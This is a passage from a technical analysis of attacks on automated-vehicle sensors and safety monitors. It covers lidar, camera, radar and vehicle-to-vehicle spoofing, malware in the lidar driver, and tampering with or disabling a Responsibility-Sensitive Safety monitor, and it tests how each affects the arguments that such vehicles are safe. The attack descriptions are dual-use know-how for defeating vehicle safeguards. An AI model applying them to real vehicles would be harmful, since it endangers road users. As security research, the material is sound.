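Manufacturers introduced fingerprinting to stop lidars interfering with one another, and it also weakened the older removal attack. In a stationary laboratory test, that attack removed at most about 20% of the points from two fingerprinting lidars, while a version that Sato and colleagues adapted to fingerprinting removed 96% to 100%. Many recent lidars also vary the timing of their pulses. This defeats the usual way of faking an object, which relies on predicting when the sensor will scan a given direction. Attackers don't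 need that prediction to remove objects by flooding the sensor with light, so faking objects on newer lidars has so far been harder than removing them.

Sato and colleagues ran their whole-vehicle tests on a development vehicle that had an older lidar and was controlled by Autoware, an open-source driving system. With no attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable dummy the size of an SUV. During the removal attack, it drove into the dummy at no more than 5 km/h. In another test, at up to 15 km/h, the vehicle stopped for a false wall and stayed there as long as the attack continued.

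These results are strong for a complete vehicle at low speed and for a detector at high speed. Sato and colleagues think a high-speed crash is very likely feasible, but they lacked the facilities to test one. Their device was expensive, and they designed it for a straight, flat road and a lidar at a known height.

Some attacks on lidar do not require the attacker to use a laser. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) reports that ordinary flat mirrors could add false objects and hide real ones by redirecting the lidar's own beams. In the experiments, this affected Autoware's object detection and triggered hazardous driving behaviour. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) describes electromagnetic interference that gets into a lidar's internal circuits, so a defence that only examines incoming light would miss the cause.

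An attacker can also falsify the car's estimate of its own position without altering the objects it detects. Many automated cars locate themselves by matching lidar data to a map. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports real-world tests on ground vehicles in which spoofing caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres, wider than a typical lane, in all three popular matching methods tested. The car could still measure the distance to a stopped vehicle correctly while its planner assigned that vehicle to the wrong lane.

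### Cameras and radar

Attacks on cameras usually exploit the neural network that interprets the image. A printed pattern that would hardly confuse a person can push the network towards the wrong label. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) summarises earlier work in which posters and altered signs caused misclassification or steering errors from various angles and in different light. It also cites an experiment in which patches on the road surface made an automated lane-centring system steer the vehicle out of its lane before a driver could react.

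Projected images can have a similar effect without leaving anything behind. The survey *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes an experiment in which a projector showed false traffic signs to a vehicle's cameras and the vehicle interpreted them as real. Other attacks degrade the camera image itself. *AD$^2$* (2026) models blur from sound waves and distortion from electromagnetic interference, as well as ghost objects that software inserts into the image.

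For systems that map camera images directly to a trajectory, researchers measure an attack's effect on the planned path. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested patches against such planners on recorded drives. For one planner, the share of cases with an unsafe time to collision rose from 4.9% to 22.8%. On a single recorded drive, the collision rate for two planners rose from 16.7% to 33.3%, while the rates of leaving the road and driving the wrong way stayed at zero.

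The collision figures equal one in six and two in six, so they may rest on very few scenes. Both planners also had collisions on that recording before any attack. The rise in unsafe time to collision was measured over many more drives and is better evidence that a patch can change a plan, though a recorded drive can't show whether a real car would have recovered a moment later.

Radar measures distance from an echo's delay and speed from its change in frequency. A transmitter that returns an altered echo can make a nonexistent object appear or give a real one a false position or speed, and a jammer can hide real echoes in noise. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on sensors, includes radar jamming among the threats to automated vehicles.

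An attacker could also hide a moving car by falsifying its measured speed so that it looks stationary. A system that discounts stationary radar echoes, as the Mach-E's did, might then discard it. Radar's usefulness as a check on the other sensors therefore depends on how the vehicle treats stationary echoes, as well as on how hard the radar is to deceive.

### Malware in the lidar's driver

Malware travels with the car, so unlike a laser, it doesn't have to be kept on target. In *Partial-Information, Longitudinal Cyber Attacks on Sensing in Autonomy*, Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied malicious code in a lidar's firmware or in its driver, the software that passes its measurements to the main computer. An attacker might install the code through a compromised update or supplier, or by physical access.

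The malware in the study received data from one lidar and had no access to the cameras, the driving software or any outside description of the scene. It could change the distance recorded for each laser beam but not the beam's direction, because the fixed message format would have exposed a change in direction. All its changes passed basic checks on the number of points and the timing of messages.

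Some attacks did not require the malware to interpret the lidar data. One inserted a false object, held it in place until the tracking software accepted it, and then moved it towards the car. Another replayed recent scans from the beginning, so the car received an out-of-date scene, and a third replayed them backwards. More elaborate attacks found a real object in the data and then removed it or shifted it nearer or farther away.

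Hallyburton and colleagues tested two of the simple attacks on Apollo in a simulator, using combined camera and lidar data. The false object made the simulated car brake hard on an empty road. The backwards replay made it crash into a stopped car that it had braked for when there was no attack.

They then ran five attacks on 171 recorded scenes from two public collections. The false-object attack succeeded in nearly 99% of cases against a lidar-only system and in about 40% against a common design that combines camera and lidar. Against the combined design, shifting a real object succeeded in almost 60% of cases and the backwards replay in nearly 50%.

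These success rates give the share of scenes in which an attack changed the number of unsafe objects in at least one frame, judged by the safe distances in RSS. They do not measure crashes, because the recorded car could not brake, swerve or hit anything. In one of the detailed examples, the backwards replay created false objects and hid real ones, but no dangerous situation followed because the vehicle concerned was changing lanes.

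### From a missed detection to a crash

Hallyburton and colleagues argue that an attack affects safety only if it changes what perception detects, lasts long enough to affect tracking, and makes either the scene or the car's picture of it more dangerous. Zhang and colleagues traced this kind of chain through 121 papers and similarly concluded that a successful attack on one component does not guarantee that the system will cause harm. The 2026 paper on self-driving platforms cites tests by Wang and colleagues in which attacks that caused more than 70% of detections to fail could still have no effect on the complete driving system.

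Tracking explains part of the difference. Suppose a lidar makes ten scans in a second, an attack has an independent 70% chance of hiding a car in each scan, and the tracker drops an object after five misses in a row. If the tracker was already tracking the car, it has a 42% chance of dropping it during that second. If the chance of hiding the car is 96% per scan, the chance of dropping it is 98%. Tracking errors are therefore far from proportional to detector errors.

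The result also depends on when the attack starts. Suppose the tracker accepts a new object only after three detections in a row. If the attack begins before the car comes into view, 70% concealment gives an 84% chance that the tracker never accepts it during that second. The rule that filters out random false alarms now works in the attacker's favour. (Both calculations treat scans as independent, which a steady attack would not respect.)

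Prediction can make a perception error more serious. According to Zhang and colleagues, it is still difficult to place a false object within 5 metres of a modern lidar with a robust detector. But a false vehicle farther away may be enough if it persists and moves, because the prediction module may extend its path into the car's own. The planner then brakes hard to avoid the predicted collision.

Sensor fusion should help, since a laser aimed at a lidar does not change the camera image, but how much it helps depends on how the system resolves disagreements between sensors. Cao and colleagues deleted the lidar points for 100 pedestrians and 100 vehicles in recorded street scenes, then ran three fusion systems on the altered data. Pedestrian detection fell from 73% to 4% in the first system, from 80% to 3% in the second and from 63% to zero in the third. Vehicle detection fell from 72% to 6%,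 from 82% to 8% and from 44% to zero, respectively.

The system that fell to zero was Autoware's, which confirmed an obstacle only if the camera and lidar detections overlapped by at least half. The camera image had not changed, but the software could not confirm what the camera found without a matching lidar detection. Requiring two sensors to agree makes it harder for an attacker to fake an object but easier to hide a real one.

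Hallyburton and colleagues met the same problem when they designed two defences. The first compared how strongly each sensor supported an object over time. It cut the success rate of the false-object attack to less than 30% and that of the replay attacks to less than 20%. The second estimated each object's three-dimensional position separately from the camera and from the lidar, then compared the two estimates. It cut the success rate of the backwards replay to about 10%.

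Both designs treated a serious disagreement between the sensors as evidence of a false object and deleted it. If an attacker had removed a real car from the lidar data, the designs then deleted the remaining record of it. The opposite rule, keeping anything that either sensor reports, would protect against removal but let an attacker stop the vehicle by making one sensor report a false object. Fusion can't avoid this choice unless the software can tell which sensor is wrong.

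An attacker can avoid disagreement between the camera and lidar by moving an object's lidar points along the camera's line of sight. A single camera measures direction well but distance poorly, so the points still match the object in the image when they shift nearer or farther. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) demonstrated control over the distance of such points in a physical experiment, but did not fully demonstrate it with both the attacker's device and the target vehicle moving. The three-dimensional comparison by Hallyburton and colleagues largely prevented false objects of this kind, although real objects still went undetected.

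A cautious planner can tolerate some errors. In the simulation by Cao and colleagues, Apollo normally stopped more than 10 metres before an obstacle, which leaves room for a short delay. But an attacker can also exploit that caution. *Beyond Crash* (2026) cites work in which seemingly harmless road conditions forced cautious planners to stop repeatedly. That harm would not appear in a collision count unless another vehicle hit the car.

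Hiding an object from a vehicle can cause a crash only if the object is in the vehicle's way. Suppose an attacker beside a crossing can hide pedestrians with 96% success, but only one passing car in 50 would have to brake for one. An attack that runs all day then endangers at most about 2% of the cars. If the attacker switches the device on only when somebody steps into the road, up to 96% of attempts endanger a car, though tracking, fusion and braking reduce that figure. Inventing an object can cause a crash without a real obstacle, but only if traffic is following closely enough to hit the car when it brakes hard.

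For premise 1, engineers therefore need the probability that an attack creates a dangerous situation for a stated speed, distance and traffic conditions. Multiplying a detector's failure rate by the number of attempts would usually overestimate it, but could underestimate it if prediction or fusion turns an intermittent error into a lasting one.

### What commercial systems resisted

Open-source systems such as Apollo and Autoware let researchers examine the whole chain, but manufacturers may use different sensors and additional checks. Sato and colleagues informed companies that use lidar before they published, and they acknowledge that commercial robotaxis may have defences they do not know about. In their test, a vehicle with an older lidar crashed into a dummy. This shows that one vehicle was vulnerable, but not how often the attack would succeed against vehicles run by Waymo or any other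 operator.

Some attacks from the academic literature worked every time against a particular function in one commercial traffic-sign recognition system, but the results did not generalise to other systems, according to a short summary of the study on the developer news site daily.dev. The researchers identified "spatial memorization", in which the system remembers signs by location, as an important reason. If a system remembers a sign after recognising it once, an attacker who wants to hide the sign has to stop the system from ever recognising it. The same memory could help an attacker who wants to make the system see a sign that isn't there, since a single false recognition may persist.

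Traffic signs test only a small part of perception, and misreading one is a less immediate danger than missing a pedestrian. Still, the finding is a good reason not to assume that an attack's success rate against an academic network will hold for a production car. One car's resistance to an attack also does not mean that another model will resist it.

For lidar, Sato and colleagues recommend newer sensors with stronger timing variation and fingerprinting, and checks that the sensor is still providing usable data. Their removal attack leaves a distinctive random scatter of points, which they expect software to recognise fairly easily. *From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025) extended the project to detecting attacks as well as carrying them out.

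After detection, the car must still choose a response. Sato and colleagues suggest slowing down, which helps a lot when the main danger is late detection, because halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter. However, this response also lets anyone who can produce the scatter slow the traffic.

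## When the monitor is misled by the same false data

If a laser hides a pedestrian from the controller, the safety monitor is supposed to detect the pedestrian anyway and brake. This works only if premise 4 holds: whatever misleads the controller does not also mislead the monitor. Designers usually support this premise by saying that the monitor is independent, but "independent" can mean several things, and some kinds of independence do not protect against some attacks.

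### Four kinds of independence

A monitor can be separate from the controller in some ways but not others. It has separate hardware if it runs on its own computer, separate software if different code interprets the data, and separate sensors if it has, for example, its own lidar. It works on a separate physical principle if it measures the road differently from the controller, for example with radar echoes instead of camera images.

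| What is separate | An attack it can stop | An attack it does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Malware on the controller's computer | A laser aimed at a lidar that both computers use |
| Software | A printed pattern that fools one particular neural network | Malware that deletes an object from the data before either program receives them |
| Sensors | Malware in the controller's own lidar | A printed pattern in view of both cameras |
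| Physical principle | A laser that blinds the controller's lidar, if the monitor uses radar | An object shaped to deceive both kinds of sensor |

Of the ways to make a monitor independent, separate software is probably the easiest to overrate. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes a lidar attack that compromised all eight of the widely used perception algorithms researchers tested it on. Some used lidar alone and others combined it with a camera, but all eight received the same false lidar points.

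### What a shared input does to the probabilities

Let C be the event that the controller overlooks a stopped car, and M the event that the monitor overlooks it. The chance that both do is always P(C) × P(M | C), where P(M | C) is the chance that the monitor fails given that the controller has failed. The two cases that matter are:

- Independent failures: P(C and M) = P(C) × P(M)
- False data in a shared input: P(C and M) ≈ P(C), because P(M | C) is close to 1

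In the earlier example, each component failed once in 1,000 occasions, so independent failures would coincide once in a million. If all the failures come from false data that both components use, both miss the stopped car about once in 1,000 encounters, and the monitor adds almost no protection. An attack also raises P(C), so the real failure rate could be higher.

Even rare attacks can make joint failures much more common than the product of the two failure rates suggests. Suppose somebody falsifies the shared input in one encounter out of 100,000, and 90% of these attacks make both components overlook the car. A million encounters would then include about ten joint failures, nine from attacks and one from coincidence, which is ten times as many as without attacks. The controller's own failures would rise only from 1,000 to about 1,009, and so would the monitor's. Engineers who measure the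 two rates separately and multiply them would therefore miss the increase in joint failures.

Safety engineers call this a common cause: one event makes two supposedly separate components fail together.

### Emergency braking with correct and corrupted distances

Researchers can measure how much coverage a monitor loses in this way, at least in simulation. Chen, Xiao and colleagues did so in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025), using OpenPilot, open-source software that steers and controls the speed of more than 300 car models while a driver supervises.

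The attacker in the experiment places printed patterns on the back of the car ahead, on the road surface, or on both. A pattern on the car makes it seem farther away, and a pattern on the road bends the software's planned path. The researchers simulated these effects by changing the neural network's output directly, by amounts taken from earlier studies, rather than drawing the patterns in the simulator. They made the distance to the car ahead 10 metres too long when the car was within 80 metres, and 38 metres too long when it was within 20 metres. For the steering attack, they changed the curvature of the path by 3%.

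OpenPilot approached a slower vehicle at 50 mph (80 km/h) in six scenarios, including one where the vehicle ahead brakes to a stop and one where a third vehicle cuts in. The experimental design included 120 runs of each attack. Every run with an attack and no safety mechanism ended in an accident, either a collision with the vehicle ahead or a departure from the lane.

The researchers then switched on different safety mechanisms:

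- Emergency braking divided the distance to the vehicle ahead by the closing speed and braked when the resulting time to collision became too short. One version received the corrupted distance and another received the correct one, as if from a separate sensor.
- A simulated driver braked or steered 2.5 seconds after a warning or a visible problem, such as a following distance of less than a car's length.
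- A command check blocked acceleration above 2 m/s² and braking harder than 3.5 m/s².
- A learned backup, a small neural network with correct data, took over when its commands differed too much from OpenPilot's.

The table gives the share of accidents that each combination prevented.

| Safety mechanisms | Data for the braking or the backup | False distance | False steering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
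| Emergency braking | Corrupted | 19% | 40% | 26% |
| Emergency braking | Correct | 100% | 41% | 42% |
| Learned backup | Correct | 33% | 40% | 23% |
| Driver | None | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| Driver and command check | None | 45% | 46% | 38% |
| Driver, command check and emergency braking | Corrupted | 51% | 47% | 50% |
| Driver, command check and emergency braking | Correct | 100% | 53% | 52% |

Emergency braking had a coverage of 1.00 against the false distance when it received correct data and 0.19 when it received corrupted data. The program and its thresholds were the same in both cases. Suppose the car is travelling at 54 km/h, 10 metres behind a vehicle that it is approaching at 18 km/h. It will hit that vehicle in two seconds, and with the correct distance the system applies 95% of full braking. If the corrupted data adds 38 metres to the distance, the system calculates a time to collision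 of 9.6 seconds and does nothing.

The corrupted distance can also mislead the driver, because the collision warning depends on the same calculation. When the simulated driver, the command check and emergency braking were all active, the driver braked in 93% of runs with the correct distance and in about 43% with the corrupted one. The command check tested only whether each command was within its limits. It did not use the distance, so it could miss an impending rear-end collision if no command was extreme.

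Correct data did not prevent every accident. Emergency braking monitors the road ahead and cannot steer, so it prevented lane departures only when it stopped the car first. The learned backup avoided nearly all the forward collisions in the false-distance attack, but the car left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it in 66% of runs. An alert driver, which a driverless vehicle lacks, was the best defence against false steering. A driver who reacted in 1 second prevented 78% of those accidents, compared with 40% for one who took 3.5 seconds.

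The mechanisms also interfered with each other. When the attacker falsified both distance and steering, the driver alone prevented 69% of accidents, but the driver with the command check and emergency braking prevented only 50% to 52%. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to emergency braking, which had priority over the driver. Their table doesn't really support this, because the driver and command check without emergency braking prevented only 38%, and adding the braking improved that result. Settling the question would require runs with the driver and emergency braking but no command check, and they list none. It does seem clear that adding a safety mechanism made the car less safe, which nobody could have predicted from the coverage of each mechanism alone.

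The 100% is an upper limit because the researchers assumed that the second source of distances was correct. A real radar or lidar makes mistakes, and an attacker may be able to deceive it. OpenPilot also crashed in 12 of 120 runs without any attack, ten of them in the scenario in which the vehicle ahead braked to a stop, so some of the accidents in the attack runs would probably have happened anyway. The difference between 100% and 19% is still very large, and only the monitor's input changed.

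### Sensors that agree on something false

The natural remedy is to give the monitor a different kind of sensor and treat disagreement as a warning. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor that does this with a camera and a lidar. It uses the car's speed and steering angle to calculate the zone around the car in which an object would matter for safety, then checks that the two sensors' object lists agree within that zone. If an attacker uses a laser to delete a stopped car from the lidar data, the lists differ and the monitor reports a problem. The tests used a model car in a laboratory and produced only a qualitative assessment, so they provide no detection rate for a safety case.

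An attacker can defeat such a check by making both sensors wrong in the same way. *Safety in Embodied AI* describes a 2021 experiment in which 3D-printed objects deceived the camera and the lidar together and evaded every fusion-based detector tested. A 2024 study used a single object against camera, lidar and radar. Such attacks need no electronics, and nothing has to follow the moving car, because the object's shape deceives the sensors.

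An attacker can also do the opposite and make both sensors register an object that isn't there. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) considers an attacker who projects an infrared pattern into the camera's view and injects matching points into the lidar data. The study used 400 test scenes built from recorded drives, each with a false car or pedestrian 20 to 40 metres ahead, and fed them to a detector that attaches image features to lidar points. The detector reported 342 of the 400 false objects as real (85.5%). The rate was 88% for cars and 83% for pedestrians.

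Engineers can learn something about the fusion software from this result, but very little about whether anybody could carry out the attack, because Khan and Hasan edited recorded data and did not build the projector or the lidar device. A real attacker would have to estimate how the car's camera and lidar are aligned, get both false signals into the same processing cycle of roughly a tenth of a second, and keep them aligned while the car moves. The result alone also doesn't show how much the false image contributed. The detector, PointPillars, was originally built for lidar data and might have accepted many of the false points without any image.

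Few attacks on sensor fusion have been published, but few researchers have tried them. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and found that only a small number dealt with fusion. Adding a sensor that works on a different physical principle makes an attack considerably harder, which is a good reason to use one, but it does not justify multiplying the two sensors' failure rates as if they failed independently.

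### Making the controller prove that the road is clear

A monitor with its own sensor still has to interpret the sensor's data, so the difficulty with falling snow returns. In *Certified Control*, Jackson and colleagues say that a monitor with simplified perception cannot be at once verifiable, tolerant (intervening only when it has to) and sensitive (preventing collisions across a wide range of normal conditions).

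A simple monitor might brake when more than 10% of the lidar points ahead are too close. A motorcycle may cover too few points to trigger it, but a lower threshold makes the car brake for snow. These examples don't prove that every simple monitor fails, but it is hard to think of one that works in traffic.

One remedy is to have the controller interpret the sensor data and the monitor check the result. Before the car continues, the controller must give the monitor a certificate containing the proposed action, sensor readings that support it, and a statement of what those readings are meant to show. Each sensor signs its readings cryptographically, so the controller can choose which readings to include but cannot invent or alter them.

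For a clear road, the certificate is a set of lidar points that cover the lane ahead like a net. The monitor makes three checks:

1. Distance: every point is at least as far away as the car needs to stop.
2. Spread: the points reach both sides, the top and the bottom of a rectangle that represents the lane.
3. Density: the gaps between neighbouring points are no larger than a fixed limit.

If an obstacle wider and taller than the permitted gaps stood within the stopping distance, at least one of the laser beams in the certificate would hit it and produce a point that is too close. The first check found no such point, so there is no such obstacle. A tall but very thin object can still fit between the points.

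The monitor needed 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the controller software that produced the certificate. Jackson and colleagues proved the monitor's code correct by hand and tried the system on a one-tenth-scale car, with confetti for snow. The controller discarded the points from the confetti and could still assemble a valid certificate from the remaining points. When the researchers made the controller also discard a real obstacle, plastic cables representing fallen branches, the discarded points left a hole in the net and the monitor did not let the car continue.

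They also tested the idea against a malicious controller, using a monitor that checks lane markings in camera images. The controller proposed false lane lines, altered images or their timestamps, sent old images, or sent nothing. The monitor detected all four attacks. It rejected images more than 0.8 seconds old and stopped the car if it received no certificate for 0.8 seconds. A car at 60 km/h travels about 13 metres in that time. They did not implement the signing of lidar points in the test car, but they measured how long it would take. With a secret key shared between sensor and monitor, signing and checking 100 points took 1.4 milliseconds.

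All this protects against a controller that produces wrong or deliberately false outputs. The guarantee still relies on trusted sensors, so it does not cover an attacker who falsifies the raw data. In that case, the outcome depends on how the attacker changes the points.

Deleting points mostly fails, because a hole in the data prevents the controller from producing a certificate, and the car stops. An ordinary monitor would treat the missing points as empty road. Stopping is an advantage over the designs in which a removal attack made the car accelerate, but it also gives the attacker an easy way to stop the car, which is a problem for premise 6.

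Moving the points is much more dangerous. The malware that Hallyburton and colleagues studied could change the distance of each lidar point but not its direction, which is enough for this attack. If the malware moves every point on a stopped car to just beyond the vehicle's stopping distance, the points still cover the lane without gaps, so the certificate passes all three checks and the vehicle drives into the stopped car.

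The signature lets the monitor reject points that malware on the main computer altered after the lidar signed them. But malware in the lidar's own firmware can alter the points first, and the lidar then signs false data.

A laser could produce something in between. The newer removal attacks scatter false points at random, and a snow filter may discard the near ones and keep the distant ones. If enough false points landed beyond the stopping distance, an uncompromised controller might build a valid certificate from them. An engineer would want to test this before relying on the design.

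Jackson and colleagues also tried a certificate that combines two physical principles. The controller had to show that lane markings in the camera image matched lidar points on the ground. The monitor correctly rejected a line of tape on a raised platform, which looked like a lane marking in the camera image. An attacker would have to deceive both sensors to get past this check. However, the software that locates the ground is too complicated to verify easily and has to be trusted.

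### Reports from other vehicles

Other vehicles can give a monitor a view from another position, which no sensor on the car can provide. In the Philadelphia crash, for example, a connected car that had just swerved round the obstruction could have reported it.

Castelino, Rothemann and colleagues (2024), in *Connected Vehicle Perception Monitoring*, propose a monitor based on this idea. Connected cars and roadside sensors broadcast lists of the objects they detect, and the monitor combines the lists into a common picture of the road. If several participants report a pedestrian in an area that a car should be able to see, but that car's list omits the pedestrian, the monitor flags a failure in the car's perception. The car can then hand control to a fallback system.

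This approach seems to give the monitor excellent independence, because the other participants may have different hardware, software, sensors and positions. The monitor could also run on a roadside computer, where a fault in the car cannot affect it, but it would then have only the data that the car transmits and might be too slow. Data from different vehicles arrive at different times, and a late position for a moving pedestrian can look like a missing or an extra pedestrian. Castelino and colleagues present a concept and a plan for simulating it, but no results yet. They also point out that the monitor can only be as good as the messages it receives.

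Signatures don't remove that dependence, because they confirm only that a message came from the holder of a secret key and that nobody changed it on the way. An attacker who controls a legitimate vehicle's computer can make it sign a false report, and the signature will be valid.

The first defence is to compare data from different vehicles. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) describes attacks that fabricate shared data in real time to make vehicles brake hard or run a greater risk of collision. The attacks succeeded in more than 86% of simulated cases. When benign vehicles compared their data to expose the fabrication, they detected 91.5% of the attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 3%.

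Those figures apply to fairly crude attacks, which invent or remove a vehicle. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes a subtler one, in which the attacker controls one connected vehicle and shifts the apparent position of a real car by at most half a metre in each update. The 2023 check compares the shared picture with what a vehicle can see for itself, and raises an alarm when the area where they conflict exceeds about 2.7 square metres. Moving a 4-metre car half a metre sideways makes them conflict over only about 2 square metres. Other checks compare all the shared data at once, and the attack changes less than 0.04% of that data.

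A half-metre error in one update would not matter much, but when the shift grows over several updates, the tracking software registers it as sideways movement and the prediction software extends that movement into the future. In the experiments, the shifts produced a tracking error of about 1.4 metres, which grew to between 3 and 5 metres in the predicted path. The receiving car may therefore predict that a vehicle driving straight in the next lane will cut in.

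Zhang, Zhang and Mao tested the effect on a complete simulated car that could react to what it perceived:

| Attack | What the car should have done | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A car in the next lane seems to move into the lane | Kept its speed on a clear road | Needless braking in 9 of 12 runs, with an average loss of 11.7 km/h in a second |
| A stopped car that partly blocks the lane seems to be outside it | Braked | Late braking in 4 of 10 runs, with less than 1.5 seconds to collision instead of 2.6 |

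These samples are small. With 4 successes in 10 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. The attack was also less effective on data recorded by real vehicles, where the false prediction brought the two cars within 3 metres of each other in 7% to 11% of cases, compared with 19% to 50% on simulated data.

The existing checks detected 4% to 13% of attacks that used these small, repeated shifts, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Random guessing at that false-alarm rate would detect 5%. Zhang, Zhang and Mao therefore developed a check that examines only the data around objects close enough to affect the car's next decision. At the same false-alarm rate, it detected 58% to 84% of the attacks on simulated data and about half on real data. If the 5% rate applies to every update and the car receives ten updates a second, the check raises a false alarm about every two seconds,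 which is too often for the car to brake each time.

An attacker could also adapt to the new check. The check works mainly by detecting the extra strength that an attacker gives false data to outweigh the data from honest vehicles. In tests on single updates of simulated data, an attacker who did not add this strength still moved the car to roughly the intended position in 42% to 68% of cases, and the check detected only 9% to 15%. The researchers say that their check is not a guaranteed solution.

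The experiment gives another reason to be sceptical of separate software. Zhang, Zhang and Mao prepared the attack on one perception network and used it against a vehicle with a different one. It succeeded in 87.5% of cases, compared with 73.3% when both vehicles had the same network. Vehicles with different networks have to translate the data they share into a common format, and the translation preserved the false position.

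If the controller and monitor both use data shared between vehicles, one vehicle sending false data can mislead both. A monitor that uses only the car's own sensors is unaffected by false messages, but it gets no warning of a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van. A car could discard received data wherever its own sensors have a good enough view, but Zhang, Zhang and Mao note that nobody has yet found a reliable way to do this without losing hidden objects.

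A simpler compromise is to let messages make the car more cautious but never less. A report of a hidden pedestrian could slow the car down, but no message could remove or shift an obstacle that the car's own sensors had detected. In the second attack in the table, the monitor would still have braked for the stopped car if its own sensors had a clear view of it. The first attack would still work, and anyone with one compromised vehicle could make the cars around it brake on a clear road.

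## When the monitor itself is altered, disabled or made to misfire

A monitor that receives false data is still the program that the engineers verified, but that is no longer certain if an attacker can reach the monitor itself. Premise 5 (the monitor in the car is the one they verified) then fails, and premise 6 (its interventions do little harm) may fail too. Kosari and colleagues point out that a vehicle certified as safe because of its good monitor may become unsafe once an attack compromises that monitor.

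An attacker can change the monitor's rule or settings, disable or delay it, stop its commands from reaching the brakes, or make it intervene when nothing is wrong. Only needless intervention is obvious from inside the car. After any of the other attacks, the car may drive normally until a situation arises in which the monitor should intervene.

### One changed number in a proven rule

The distance rule in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) shows how small a change can be enough. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, derive the smallest safe gap between a car and another car ahead of it travelling in the same direction:

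d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

If the result is negative, the required gap is zero. The symbols mean:

- d: the gap from the front of the rear car to the back of the front car
- v: the speed of the rear car, which carries the monitor
- w: the speed of the front car
- ρ: the rear car's response time before it starts to brake
- a: the most that the rear car may accelerate during that time
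- b: the least braking that the rear car will then apply
- B: the most braking that the front car will apply

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, in the worst case, where it is still accelerating. The third is its braking distance from the higher speed it has reached by then. The last term subtracts the distance in which the front car can stop.

Whenever the gap falls below the safe distance d, the rear car must respond within time ρ and then brake at a rate of at least b until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof that this prevents collisions is by induction. When the gap becomes unsafe, the car still has just enough room to stop, so it avoids a collision in that episode, and the same reasoning applies to the next one. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) also formally verified the rule for cars travelling in the same direction and for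 cars driving towards each other.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with ρ = 1 second, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The required gap is 30 + 1 + 128 − 56.25 = 102.75 metres. If an attacker changes only b, from 4 to 8 m/s², the third term falls from 128 to 64 and the required gap falls to 38.75 metres.

The proof still holds, but it guarantees only that a rear car braking at b or harder will not hit the car in front. If the road is wet and the rear car can brake at only 4 m/s², the proof's assumption is false and the guarantee no longer applies. In the worst case the rule allows for, the rear car would hit the front car at a closing speed of about 19 m/s, or 69 km/h.

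Other settings in the same formula also offer an attacker useful changes:

| Setting changed | Required gap at 30 m/s |
|---|---|
| None | 103 m |
| Own minimum braking, from 4 to 8 m/s² | 39 m |
| Front car's maximum braking, from 8 to 4 m/s² | 47 m |
| Response time, from 1 to 0.5 seconds | 79 m |
| Front car's maximum braking, from 8 m/s² to an extremely high value | 159 m |

The car would probably not detect the change to b. The monitor would run the right program, send its messages on time and intervene less often, so passengers might even find the ride smoother. At a gap of 39 metres, a car that held its speed for a second and then braked at 4 m/s² would still stop in time unless the vehicle ahead braked harder than about 4.3 m/s². Most braking in traffic is gentler than that, so the change could go undetected for a long time.

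A check that the monitor's code is unchanged would not detect altered settings if they are stored separately. Settings may also change for good reasons. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulation to fix reasonable values, but allow different values for wet roads, ice and snow. An attacker might then only have to keep the monitor on its dry-road settings when it rains.

The proof, the code review and the test reports would still be correct for the monitor the engineers examined. But they are connected to this car by the claim that its monitor enforces a gap of 103 metres, and that claim would be false. The coverage figure would no longer apply either, since Terrosi and colleagues showed that it is specific to the pair of controller and monitor tested.

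Regulators already recognise this kind of attack. UN Regulation No. 155, on vehicle cybersecurity, lists falsified settings for a vehicle's key functions as a threat, such as changes to brake data or the airbag deployment threshold. It also lists two attacks through software updates, in which somebody alters the software before a properly working update process begins or steals the manufacturer's cryptographic keys. In both cases, the car may find the signature valid and install the altered monitor.

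A proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a website on vehicle regulations, would add software identification to UN rules including those on braking and emergency braking. This would make it easier to tie test results to a particular software version, but it would not establish premise 5 by itself, because altered software could report the old version number.

### A monitor that has gone quiet

An attacker can also prevent the monitor from applying its rule in time without changing the rule. Regulation 155 gives two examples of how attackers might disrupt a vehicle's systems. They might flood the CAN bus with messages, or send a control unit so many messages that it develops faults.

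Delaying a monitor can be almost as harmful as disabling it. In the RSS example, an extra half-second raises the true response time from 1 to 1.5 seconds and the gap the car needs from 103 to 127 metres. The monitor would still act at 103 metres, 24 metres too late, because its response-time setting would be unchanged at 1 second.

Whether the car can detect that its monitor has been disabled depends on how the attacker disables it. Designers can have the monitor send a regular signal to show that it is running, and have the car slow down or stop if the signal is missing. Flooding the network would probably interrupt that signal, but malware inside the monitor could keep sending it without checking anything.

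Ordinary driving would then give little sign of trouble. At the earlier rates of 50 kilometres a day and one dangerous situation per million kilometres, a car needs its monitor about once in 55 years. A monitor that also enforces a following distance intervenes more often, so a lack of interventions might eventually be noticeable in the fleet's records, although an easy route would produce similar records.

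An attack on the monitor invalidates its measured coverage and, if the attack only delays the monitor, its timing tests as well. If coverage was 0.99, disabling the monitor makes the car crash 100 times as often, even if the attacker does nothing else.

### A brake command that never arrives

In this attack, the monitor detects the stopped car and sends a braking command, but the command is lost or another message overrides it. The attacker needs access to the network or the brake controller but does not have to change the monitor's software, so a check of that software would not reveal the attack.

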